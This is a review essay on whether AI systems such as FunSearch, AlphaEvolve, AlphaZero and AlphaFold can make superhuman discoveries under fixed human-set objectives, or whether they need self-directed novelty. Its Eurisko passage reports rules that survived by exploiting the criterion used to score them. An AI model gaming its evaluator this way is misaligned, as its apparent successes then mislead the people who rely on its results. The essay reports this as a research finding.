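# Superhuman Discoveries under Fixed Human-Specified Objectives

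## Fixed objectives, evaluators and superhuman results

Over the past decade, several AI systems have surpassed the results of human experts in board games, protein biology, combinatorics and algorithm design. In each case, people decided beforehand what would count as a good result, and the system could not change that decision. For example, a system had to win under the rules of chess or match protein structures that laboratories had already measured. Researchers disagree about whether a system must also choose for itself which new things are worth pursuing before it can innovate in any full sense.

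*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, reports that FunSearch, a program from Google DeepMind, found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. A cap set is a collection of points, each written as a string of 0s, 1s and 2s, in which no three points lie on a line. The largest that mathematicians had previously constructed in eight dimensions had 496 points. The researchers wrote the function that counted the points, and FunSearch only tried to increase the count. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that work of this type stays within the concepts, space of admissible solutions and criteria of success that people supply. In their view, open-ended innovation requires a system to expand its own stock of concepts, and its target and measure of progress should not stay fixed permanently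 as it does so.

One can hold this position and still accept the cap set result, and Cao and Yang themselves describe recent AI-assisted discovery as a run of strong successes. The disagreement is over how far such successes can go, and it is hard to follow without knowing exactly what was fixed, what "superhuman" means in a given case, and how the result was checked.

### Search under a fixed objective

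Let X be the set of candidates a system can produce, and let f be a score that people chose before the search began. The system looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x)$$

and cannot alter f along the way. The procedure that computes f is the evaluator; many papers call it a verifier. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses the same formula for AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, with computer programs as the candidates. For a proof the formula shrinks to a yes-or-no condition: find a certificate that the checker accepts. That difference matters in practice, because a search that improves by small steps needs to know which of two failures came closer. Romera-Paredes and colleagues leave theorem proving out of FunSearch's scope for this reason. They contrast it with MAX-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many logical clauses as possible, where the number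 of satisfied clauses supplies a graded score.

FunSearch looks for higher values of f by repeatedly generating and scoring programs. The user writes the scoring function and a starting program, which can be as trivial as a function that always returns zero. FunSearch then draws two programs from its database, favoring high scores and short code, and places them in a prompt in order of score, followed by the empty header of a third function. A large language model writes the body of that function. An evaluator runs the new program on the chosen inputs and discards it if it exceeds its time or memory limit or returns invalid output. Otherwise, the program is stored in the database with its score and can be used in later prompts.

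The language model's weights never change during the search, so any progress accumulates in the database. FunSearch divides the database into separate populations, called islands, to keep the search from settling on one mediocre idea. Every four hours it wipes the worse-performing half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a game-playing system that runs a related loop but uses the score to change the generator itself, a neural network. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, the rules score the outcome as −1, 0 or +1, and training adjusts the network so that it predicts outcomes better and favours the moves that the search favoured.

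AlphaFold fits the formula during training, but not when it predicts a new structure. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins. During training, the candidate x is a setting of the network's weights, and f measures how closely the predicted positions match those found by experiment (strictly, training minimises the mismatch). The trained network then predicts each new structure directly, without an outside score to guide it. AlphaFold therefore has a fixed objective, but it does not search for each answer as FunSearch does.

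### What people fix and what they leave open

People can settle each of four things in advance or leave it to the system: the evaluator, the question, the language in which candidates are written, and the search strategy.

In the cases discussed here, people chose the question. A diagram in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) shows the human defining the "What?" and the system working out the "How?".

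The language in which candidates are expressed receives less attention than it deserves. FunSearch could rewrite only one short function, which ranks points by priority, inside a fixed program that adds points to the cap set greedily. AlphaZero's chess network chooses among 4,672 encoded moves. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of code, up to hundreds of lines, and its users decide whether a candidate is the mathematical object itself, a program that builds the object, or a program that searches for it. Each choice rules out some discoveries and makes others easier to reach. Romera-Paredes and colleagues accept that their fixed skeleton may constrain what FunSearch can find, but report better results with it because the language model then writes only the critical part of the program. Cao and Yang's objection concerns the language at least as much as the evaluator, because a search through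 a given vocabulary can recombine its terms endlessly without adding a new one.

People supplied the evaluator in every case, though in AlphaEvolve a language model can do part of the grading. Users can add scores for properties that are hard to program, such as the simplicity of a solution. The user chooses the property and the model grades how far a candidate has it, so part of f depends on the model's grading.

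These systems have the most freedom in their search strategy. Engineers designed the island scheme and AlphaZero's tree search, but a model proposes which program or move to try next. In AlphaEvolve, a language model can also write instructions for its own prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate database alongside the solutions. A system can therefore revise much of its own method while f stays as people specified it.

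The objectives were also fixed for a single run more than for a whole project. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject experts who worked with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that steered it towards valid solutions. The FunSearch researchers read one of its programs, noticed a symmetry in it, and restarted the search in the much smaller space of symmetric objects. The scoring method stayed fixed during a run, but people changed the set-up between runs as they learned more. In these projects, evidence that a fixed objective sufficed for a discovery therefore applies only to the run that produced it.

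### Meanings of "superhuman"

The word "superhuman" covers at least three achievements, which need not come together.

One meaning of "superhuman" is performing better than experts at a task they also do. Silver and colleagues use the word this way when they call AlphaZero superhuman at chess. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. No human played in the match, but we can safely infer that AlphaZero is stronger than human players, because chess programs had moved steadily further beyond human level in the two decades after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

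A system can also produce a result that no expert had, as with the 512-point cap set. Checking this result requires no contest, only confirming that the set satisfies the condition and has more points than the best known one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues see a further benefit in that the language model cannot have merely retrieved a result that surpasses the published record from its training data. But a new result may teach very little, since a bare list of 512 strings of digits would show mathematicians that such a set exists without explaining why.

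The most demanding of the three is knowledge that experts can learn from. FunSearch produces programs that people can read. The code behind the cap set checked whether the same digit appeared at matching positions counted from the front and from the back, and researchers used that clue to work out an explicit construction by hand. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people improve their win rate against AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero, by studying how it plays. The paper defines a system as open-ended when its successive products stay both novel and learnable to an observer. AlphaGo meets that definition, though only within one game.

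AlphaFold fits these meanings awkwardly. In CASP14, a blind assessment that uses recently solved structures still hidden from the entrants, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Experimenters could already determine such structures, but each one took months to years. AlphaFold was faster, which made it feasible to cover many more proteins. Whether its predictions add understanding is a separate question.

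Cao and Yang require a system to produce a new concept that makes a whole class of previously unsolvable problems solvable. A system could beat every expert, set records and instruct its users without producing such a concept.

### Conditions of checking

How a search can proceed depends heavily on what it takes to check a candidate. Cao and Yang distinguish three situations.

Checking is practical at scale when it is fast, automatic and reliable enough to repeat thousands or millions of times. Software tests and proof checkers, for example, give a clear pass or fail. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* argues that the strongest AI-assisted discoveries have come largely from fields with this kind of checking, including mathematics, code and simulation-based science. Reliability matters as much as speed because a search favors whatever the evaluator rewards, including its errors.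 The paper therefore treats an accepted candidate as strongly warranted only if the evaluator is reliable, and limits this route to discovery to domains that have evaluators.

In other fields the criterion is clear, but applying it is slow or expensive. Testing a biological hypothesis may take months of experiments, and testing a drug candidate may take years of trials. Researchers can instead use a proxy evaluator, such as a simulation or a trained predictor, which is faster but may not match the real measurement.

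In the remaining situation, there is no criterion because nobody yet knows what would count as success. Cao and Yang's examples are concepts such as entropy and the gene, whose worth became visible through the theories and technologies that later used them, rather than through an improvement on an existing score. More money or faster laboratories would help with a slow test, but not with a missing criterion. The examples are persuasive about how hindsight works in the history of science, but they are weaker evidence about what a machine could do. They describe how human communities came to value a concept, and leave open whether an earlier, cruder score would have picked it out.

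How long an evaluation can take depends on how many candidates a search has to try. FunSearch draws millions of samples from its language model and needs each evaluation to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so it can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. It also reduces computation by giving candidates increasingly difficult tests and dropping the weak ones early. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematical problems, notes that when each evaluation runs for a fixed time, total processor time grows in proportion to the number of calls to the language model.

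Evaluation costs vary widely, as a rough calculation shows. For a problem closely related to cap sets, Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that generating and scoring two million programs takes 160 parallel evaluators two days and costs 800 to 1,400 dollars. Each program therefore takes about 14 seconds of one evaluator's time and costs less than a tenth of a cent, including the language model. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* cites a 2009 estimate that determining one protein structure by experiment cost about 70,000 dollars. That is at least a hundred million times the cost per program, and two million evaluations at that price would cost 140 billion dollars.

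The table compares the main cases. A TPU is Google's specialised chip for neural networks. The AlphaZero figure is the total chip time divided by the 44 million chess games played in training.

| Case | Who set the objective | What evaluates | Rough cost of one evaluation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Researchers, who adopted the rules of chess, shogi and Go | The rules, applied to each finished game | About 4 TPU-seconds to play a chess game; almost nothing to score it | Silver and colleagues |
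| AlphaFold | Researchers, who chose the measure of error | Comparison with structures known from experiment | Little for the comparison; months to years of work behind each known structure | Jumper and colleagues |
| FunSearch | The user, who writes the scoring function | A program that checks the constructed object and measures it | About 14 seconds on one evaluator | Romera-Paredes and colleagues |
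| AlphaEvolve | The user, who writes one or more scoring functions | Programs that run and score each candidate | From seconds to about 100 compute-hours | Novikov and colleagues |
| Laboratory searches | Researchers, who name the property or effect they want | Experiments, stress tests or clinical trials | Months for a biological hypothesis, years for a drug | Cao and Yang |

Novikov and colleagues place tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope, which separates the last row from the one above it. AlphaFold is harder to place. Comparing a prediction with a known structure is quick, but only because laboratories had spent decades determining structures and depositing them in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive on which AlphaFold trained. When the archive held nearly 90,000 entries, *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* estimated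 that determining them all again would cost between 1 and 10 billion dollars.

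## The view that superhuman innovation needs self-directed novelty

The experimental case for this view comes from work on evolutionary algorithms, which, like FunSearch, produce new candidates from the higher-scoring earlier ones. The score normally measures how close a candidate comes to a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that on hard problems this score can itself prevent the search from succeeding.

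### Deceptive objectives and novelty search

An objective is deceptive when following its score leads a search away from the steps that would reach the goal. Lehman and Stanley give the example of the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push the fingers together, but a score based on how close the fingers are to being free would penalise that move. They expect the problem to get worse as goals become more ambitious, because people know less about which intermediate steps to reward.

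They use a loose working definition, in which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Deception therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and a better search method may solve a problem that another fails to solve.

Novelty search, the alternative they propose, takes the goal out of the score altogether. The program runs each candidate, records what it did as a list of numbers, and compares this behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

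$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour, and the experimenter chooses k. A behaviour scores higher the less it resembles those already tried. If the score passes a threshold, the candidate joins the archive, which lowers the score of similar behaviours from then on. The program still checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, but only to determine when to stop.

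Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and evolution altered the network. In the score-driven runs, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. In the novelty-driven runs, it scored higher the further it finished from where other robots had finished. As a control, a third set of runs assigned scores at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot able to reach the goal.

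| Maze | Score-driven | Novelty-driven | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not run |

Both methods always solved the medium maze, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and score-driven search needed 56,334. The hard maze has dead ends that run close to the goal, so a robot has to pass through areas with much lower scores to reach the goal. On that maze, score-driven search did no better than random selection.

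The researchers designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so the result proves that such problems exist but not that they are common. This objection applies less to their second experiment, in which they evolved controllers for a two-legged robot, a standard test in the field, and measured how far it walked in 15 simulated seconds. Over 50 runs of each method, novelty search averaged 4.04 metres and the score-driven search averaged 2.88. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from the score-driven search walked 6.8.

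The last row of the table is relevant to a common objection, that novelty search struggles in very large spaces. With two walls gone, a robot could finish somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. But when Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its route, which gave 400 numbers for every behaviour, novelty search did about as well as before, so size alone was not the problem. Novelty search seems to struggle where candidates can easily differ in ways unrelated to the problem. Lehman and Stanley recommend it for tasks whose constraints limit what a candidate can do, and they warn against concluding that it is better than objective-based search in general.

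These results are also hard to use as an argument for self-directed novelty, in which a system chooses for itself which new things are worth pursuing, because people wrote the formula for ρ and chose to compare robots by their final positions. The choice of final position mattered a good deal, since novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs when the researchers compared robots by their distance from the goal instead. The experiments are good evidence against always using closeness to the goal as a guide, but they don't establish whether the system has to choose the replacement.

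### Stepping stones and Picbreeder

Stanley and Lehman's 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* extends the argument from mazes to human achievement. They argue that an ambitious result depends on earlier ones, which they call stepping stones, and that these seldom resemble what they eventually lead to. Judging each step by its likeness to the goal therefore means discarding the steps that matter. They think it is better to keep whatever is interesting in its own right and see where it leads. Stanley applies the same reasoning to scientific breakthroughs in the Night Science podcast episode *Why greatness cannot be planned with Kenneth Stanley*.

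Apart from the mazes, they rely most on evidence from Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and his students built for evolving pictures. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), a user saw 15 similar images and clicked on the most interesting one, and the site then produced a new set of variations. A small network of mathematical functions generated each image by turning the coordinates of each point into a shade of grey or a colour. Users could publish an image for others to evolve further.

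Stanley once tried to breed more alien faces from one that another user had bred, but random mutations gave him something that looked like a car, according to the University of Central Florida (2015), where he taught. In slides for a workshop on innovation, Stanley concludes that "the only way to find the car was by not looking for it". Someone searching for cars would have passed over the alien face because it did not look like a car.

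Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this anecdote experimentally. They set six images that Picbreeder users had already evolved as targets for the same algorithm, with the same image encoding. The only important change was that a score for resemblance to the target replaced the human user. The search reproduced the simpler images with networks much larger than necessary, and it failed to reproduce the more complex ones. Users had evolved one image on the site, the Skull, in only 74 generations, by way of pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

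The algorithm had produced all six images before, so neither it nor the encoding explains the failure. But the comparison favours undirected search in one respect, because Woolley and Stanley chose as targets images that users had already found. There is little reason to think that a second group of users, starting afresh, would have found the Skull either. The experiment shows that selecting images for their resemblance to a particular distant target is a poor way to reach it, but it does not measure how many dull images users had to breed for each good one.

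Most stepping stones lead nowhere, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will be useful. Lehman and Stanley accept this and regard a wider search as necessary to get anywhere at all. They also concede that novelty can become pointless. A search in the maze could go on forever producing robots that stop in slightly different places, which would not interest a human observer.

Picbreeder avoided this because people chose the images. The site had no common target, but human taste directed it at every step, so its results are weak evidence that a machine can do the same unaided. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes an attempt to remove this reliance on people by replacing the users with models that process both images and text. The models found novel images, and the paper prints hand-picked examples, but it still calls creating credibly open-ended artificial systems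 an open problem.

### From open-endedness to superintelligence

Hughes and colleagues ask what a superhuman system would have to be like, whatever method it used to search. Their answer depends on a formal definition of an open-ended system, which involves an observer who watches the system's products appear one after another. Having seen everything up to time t, the observer predicts the product that will appear at a later time T. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E stands for its average over chance variation in the products. The system is novel if

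$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, whatever the observer has seen so far, and whichever future product one picks, a still later product will be harder to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This means that seeing more of the history always makes a given future product easier to predict. An open-ended system satisfies both conditions.

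A television that shows random noise illustrates why novelty and learnability are both necessary. An observer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, and after that the only surprise left is randomness that further watching can't reduce, so the television is learnable but not novel. Now suppose someone keeps switching it to a new channel, each with its own arbitrary kind of noise. Every switch brings a surprise, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so the television is novel but not learnable. Hughes and colleagues contrast this with a research student reading another laboratory's papers. Later papers keep surprising the student, but the earlier ones make them easier to follow.

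The choice of ℓ determines what counts as interesting. For example, a student reading a paper attends to its method and ignores its font, so only errors about the method count. Two observers who care about different features can therefore disagree about whether the same system is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues want systems whose products are valuable to people, so they give priority to human observers.

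Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. Such an intelligence, by definition, performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Humans build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses them must be capable of it too. They also argue, on practical grounds, that training on ever larger fixed datasets is unlikely to produce this ability, because a system can keep surprising an observer only by continually adjusting to what that observer has already seen. They present this as a matter of efficiency and do not claim that a suitable dataset is impossible.

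The main argument depends on which tasks the definition covers. A system could outperform every person on a very long list of tasks and still eventually stop producing anything new, because outperforming people doesn't require endless novelty. If the list includes making discoveries for as long as humanity can, the conclusion follows, but only because the definition already contains it. Hughes and colleagues also offer a weaker notion, in which a system counts as open-ended up to some time horizon, which makes the claim easier to accept but less striking.

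Learnability causes a different problem. Hughes and colleagues point out that a system would stop being open-ended for human observers if its products became too complex for them to understand. The system might still outperform them, so superhuman ability does not guarantee open-endedness from a human point of view, though a more capable observer might still find the system open-ended.

Even if the conclusion holds, it concerns a system's output, and neither formula contains a term for who chose the goal. Hughes and colleagues treat agents that set their own goals as an extension of ordinary reinforcement learning, and they class AlphaGo as open-ended although people told it to win at Go. They come closest to self-direction with what they call a proxy observer, a component inside the system that estimates what people would find novel and learnable and steers the search accordingly. They also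 want people to keep some control over direction, warning that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins, an open-ended system might spend its search on obscure theorems or useless proteins. Their paper is therefore a better argument for continuing novelty than for letting a system decide alone what is worth finding.

### Inventing concepts and judging them

Cao and Yang argue for self-direction more directly, because their subject is what happens inside a system. One of the two shortcomings they identify in current systems is the "vocabulary gap", the difficulty of inventing new concepts and making them reusable. Their example is a model that has never encountered mathematics and sees pictures of five apples, seven chairs and three people. They say no current system would form the concept of number unprompted and keep it for later use.

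They state two conditions that a new concept π has to meet. Let V be the existing vocabulary and V′ the vocabulary with π added. Let F be a family of tasks, and let B be the budget for searching. Write L_V(π) for the length of the definition of π in the old vocabulary. Write L_V^B(f) for the length of the shortest solution to task f that the search can find within its budget, and count this length as infinite if the search finds none. The condition they call amortised compression is

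$$L_V(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L_{V'}^{B}(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L_V^{B}(f)$$

The new concept has to shorten solutions across the whole family by more than the length of its own definition. This excludes a label that helps with only a single case. "Number" passes because it applies to any collection of objects. The other condition, feasibility extension, requires that some tasks in F had no solution within the budget before π was introduced and have one afterwards.

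If the two conditions are taken literally, a single task that was unsolvable before makes the sum on the right infinite. Any concept that makes the whole family solvable then satisfies the compression condition, however long its definition. If one task remains unsolvable, both sums are infinite and the condition fails, even if the concept helped with every other task. Limiting the sums to tasks solvable both before and after would fix both problems. Cao and Yang describe their framework as mainly conceptual and say its definitions need sharpening.

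Cao and Yang also acknowledge that an existing program, DreamCoder, already adds to its own vocabulary on a small scale. As it solves programming tasks, it turns recurring code fragments into reusable functions, then uses the larger library on later tasks. People supply its tasks and its evaluator. If a system can add to its vocabulary under these conditions, inventing concepts does not by itself require freedom from a fixed objective. Cao and Yang therefore see knowing which inventions to keep as the deeper obstacle.

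Cao and Yang call this the "verifier gap". Some of a new concept's value lies in problems that nobody can state until the concept exists, so an evaluator built for today's problems will miss that value. They suggest that in human science, many people follow their curiosity in directions that look unpromising, and the community finds out later which directions mattered. They propose that artificial systems may similarly need many explorers that keep apparently useless concepts until a use turns up. This is close to the stepping-stone argument, applied to concepts instead of pictures.

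An existing mathematical formulation of machine curiosity rewards a system for getting better at compressing its own experience. Cao and Yang think this is the closest to what they want. But it measures progress against the system's current experience and type of model, so it too would undervalue a concept that becomes useful only later.

Their paper ranks systems on four levels, from L0 to L3. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are at L1 because they improve candidates in a loop while the evaluator stays fixed. DreamCoder is at L2. An L3 system would decide for itself which gaps in its understanding to pursue, invent concepts to fill them, and revise its own standards of success as it worked. Cao and Yang find no system at L3.

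Douglas Lenat's discovery program Eurisko was an early attempt at this kind of freedom, and it turned out badly. It could revise its own rules of thumb, including those for judging what was worth pursuing. Cao and Yang recount that some rules survived by exploiting the criterion used to score them. Lenat's earlier program, the Automated Mathematician, seemed rich in new concepts in large part because of how he had encoded it. Random changes to its code often happened to correspond to meaningful mathematics.

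To guard against these failures, Cao and Yang want a system to check its provisional standards against real outcomes, and to keep a concept only if it continues to be useful across later tasks. Both safeguards depend on something the system cannot rewrite, so it is unclear how far a system could extend its own evaluator before its apparent successes stopped being evidence of real progress. Cao and Yang also cite a theoretical result by Avestimehr and colleagues on systems that retrain themselves, in which human guidance is one of the conditions for strong discovery. That result fits poorly with the idea of a system that innovates entirely by itself.

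### Three strengths of the claim

If this view means that no superhuman discovery is possible without self-directed novelty, the 512-point cap set refutes it, because FunSearch found the set without being able to change the function that counted the points. None of the works discussed here defends such a strong claim. Lehman and Stanley suggest only that direct search will not reach some objectives in a reasonable time, and each supposed case needs its own evidence.

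Someone could instead hold that an unending stream of superhuman discoveries requires self-direction. The cap set does not refute this. The eight-dimensional space contains only 3⁸, or 6,561, points, so a search scored on the size of the set can break the record only a limited number of times. Hughes and colleagues describe a comparable slowdown in AdA, an agent that learned from a space of 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limits of the task space and of the agent's neural network. People could enlarge both without letting the agent set its own goals. A fixed rule can also cover infinitely many problems, such as finding the largest cap set in every dimension, though the answers might stop being surprising after a while.

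Another version of the claim is that no system could make superhuman discoveries across a wide range of fields unless it chose its own directions. Hughes and colleagues observe that self-play in one game cannot by itself produce science that combines ideas from distant fields. But people can write a separate objective for each new field, as they have done for games, proteins and mathematics, and this works wherever somebody can define success. This version therefore depends on how much important discovery lies in areas where nobody can define success. It is also easier to defend for a system working alone than for one whose users keep revising its objectives as they learn from the results.

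## The view that a fixed objective is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that a single objective can lead a system to develop many different skills, because pursuing even a simple goal in a complicated world requires them. On this view, designers don't have to define success separately for every ability, which would limit the system to abilities they had thought of.

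### One reward, many abilities

Their argument belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step t the agent chooses an action A_t on the basis of H_t, its history of observations and actions so far. The environment responds with a new observation and a number R_t, the reward. If α is the rule by which the agent chooses, the aim is

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big], \qquad A_t = \alpha(H_t)$$

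This is a version of the formula for fixed-objective search in which each candidate is a whole way of behaving and its score is its expected total reward.

A squirrel that only tries to minimise hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and perhaps mislead its rivals about where they are. Nobody needs to list these abilities in advance. In a more extreme example, Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation. They think the choice of reward may matter fairly little, because many different rewards would require similar abilities.

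The hypothesis is stronger than the observation that people can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly. For example, an engineer could reward an agent for every grammatical sentence, but Silver and colleagues expect language to appear without such a reward, because talking helps an agent get other things it is rewarded for.

The main practical example given for this view is AlphaZero playing Go. Its only reward came from the result of each game. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. AlphaZero learned all of them together, along with skills that nobody had satisfactorily formalised, such as balancing influence against territory.

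TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is almost too vague to mean anything, and that the support for it only shows that known solutions are consistent with it. This is fair for the squirrel, since one can describe any animal's behaviour afterwards as maximising something, but less fair for AlphaZero, because researchers set the reward before the abilities appeared.

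Silver and colleagues make two claims. The first is that behaviour which maximises reward must include whatever abilities the environment requires, which is close to true by definition. The second is that real learning systems will learn such behaviour. They offer this as a conjecture, do not guarantee how much experience it would take, and accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Lehman and Stanley's hard maze was such an environment for score-driven search, even though a robot that reached the goal would have had the best possible score. Deceptive objectives are therefore a problem only for the second claim.

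Silver and colleagues also allow an agent to learn from an internal reward that differs from the designer's goal but serves it, much as hunger serves reproduction. A reward for curiosity could be one example. Someone can therefore believe that a fixed goal is enough and still expect a good system to spend much of its time looking for novelty.

### Rewards that change with user feedback

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) concede that agents like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. Large language models gained breadth by learning from human data, but Silver and Sutton think the field thereby lost agents' ability to discover knowledge for themselves.

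Silver and Sutton think language models are limited partly by how people reward them. Typically an expert judges a proposed answer before anyone has tried it, so the model cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or tensile strength for a system designing materials. People can still supply such a reward, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it rather than judging its recipe.

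AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, is one of their examples. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proof system, and became the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver (2025), in the abstract of a later talk, *The Era of Experience*, adds DiscoRL, which he says discovered reinforcement learning algorithms better than any that people had designed. If he is right, the search can produce even the method of learning.

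A single measured quantity is a poor way to steer a general assistant, and Silver and Sutton sketch a more flexible reward. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number, which the agent maximises. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network so that the system as a whole maximises user feedback.

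The lower-level reward is not fixed, because it changes while the agent learns. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton note that the user's feedback could be treated as a single overall reward, which the agent pursues by constructing the lower-level one. On that reading, the instruction to satisfy the user stays fixed. But it is fixed in a much weaker sense than an objective such as the size of a cap set, since nobody can write down beforehand what score a given result will receive, and users may change their minds. AlphaEvolve's users revised their objectives between runs, whereas this scheme allows revision during a run. People stay in charge of the objective without having to finish specifying it before the search begins.

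Silver and Sutton see this flexibility as a safety benefit, because people's signs of concern could correct a bad reward before it did serious harm. They add that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

### Goals that a reward cannot express

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that a single number cannot represent everything an intelligent agent has to weigh. Silver and colleagues had proposed handling several goals by taking a weighted sum, but weighted sums miss some compromises. Suppose three designs score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for safety and speed. Many people would choose the balanced design, but no choice of weights ranks it first. With weights w and 1 − w, it scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5.

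Rating each design by the lower of its two scores would select the balanced one. That rating is still a single number, so the example counts mainly against weighted sums. Vamplew and colleagues give a harder case, strict priorities, where no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety. No single number can reproduce such an ordering over a continuous range of outcomes, but for a finite list of candidates, a weighted sum can if the weight on safety is large enough.

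They also consider the reply that an agent with one overall reward might develop several internal ones, as evolution produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. They accept that this is conceivable, but they think it is more practical for engineers to design the separate rewards than to rely on the agent to develop them. That is good engineering advice, but it leaves open whether one reward could be enough in principle. They grant that a game like Go may have a single clear objective.

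Even if Vamplew and colleagues are right, their argument does little to support self-directed novelty. People can fix a list of goals in advance as easily as a single one, and AlphaEvolve's users already write several scoring functions for one problem.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves a different limit. It studies Markov rewards, which depend only on what happens at the current step. It defines a task as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, or a ranking of sequences of events. For each type, it shows that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them.

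One of their examples has two states and two actions, A and B, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. It may choose A in the first state and B in the second, or the reverse. If both behaviours are to earn the maximum reward, A and B must be equally good in each state. But then choosing A in both states also earns the maximum, even though the task forbids it. No Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid either.

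Abel and colleagues also found such tasks when they generated sets of acceptable behaviours at random. Their environments were small, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. They provide an efficient algorithm that constructs a reward for a given task in a finite environment, or shows that none exists.

A reward that depended on the previous move would handle both examples. Abel and colleagues leave out rewards based on history partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning becomes difficult. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to determine exactly when a reward can express a goal. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), they extend the analysis to behaviour that depends on history and to environments that an agent can only partly observe.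 A scalar reward still cannot express goals involving values that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale, according to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

These results concern the older reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals amount to maximising expected total reward. Silver and colleagues separate it from their own hypothesis, which is about the abilities that arise from pursuing any one reward. An agent could develop great intelligence by collecting pebbles even if other tasks had no suitable reward. In practice, people can use this method for discovery only when they can score the goal, as they can with the size of a cap set. A system that chose its own goals would face the same limit if it had to express them as Markov rewards.

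### What one counterexample refutes

The strongest claim for self-directed novelty, that no superhuman discovery is possible without it, has the form

$$\forall r\ [D(r) \rightarrow S(r)]$$

If a system makes even one superhuman discovery without directing its own search for novelty, that refutes the claim that such discoveries require self-direction. This holds no matter how lucky or expensive the discovery was, or how many others did need self-direction.

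A defender of the claim has to dispute one of those two facts. They could say that only a new concept counts as a superhuman discovery, but this replaces the original claim with a narrower one. Or they could look for self-direction hidden in the search, where self-play is the most likely source. They can't defend the claim by crediting the people who designed and revised the search, because those people's choices are not the system's own, though their contribution does mean that the system achieved less alone.

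One result does not refute the claims about an unending stream of discoveries or about discovery across many fields. No finite record of successes, however long, can show that a stream never ends, so the first claim becomes testable only when its defenders specify a time period. The claim about breadth is easier to test, since one system making discoveries in many unrelated fields under a single fixed objective would refute it. AlphaZero, AlphaFold and FunSearch do not refute it, even together, because they are separate systems with separate objectives.

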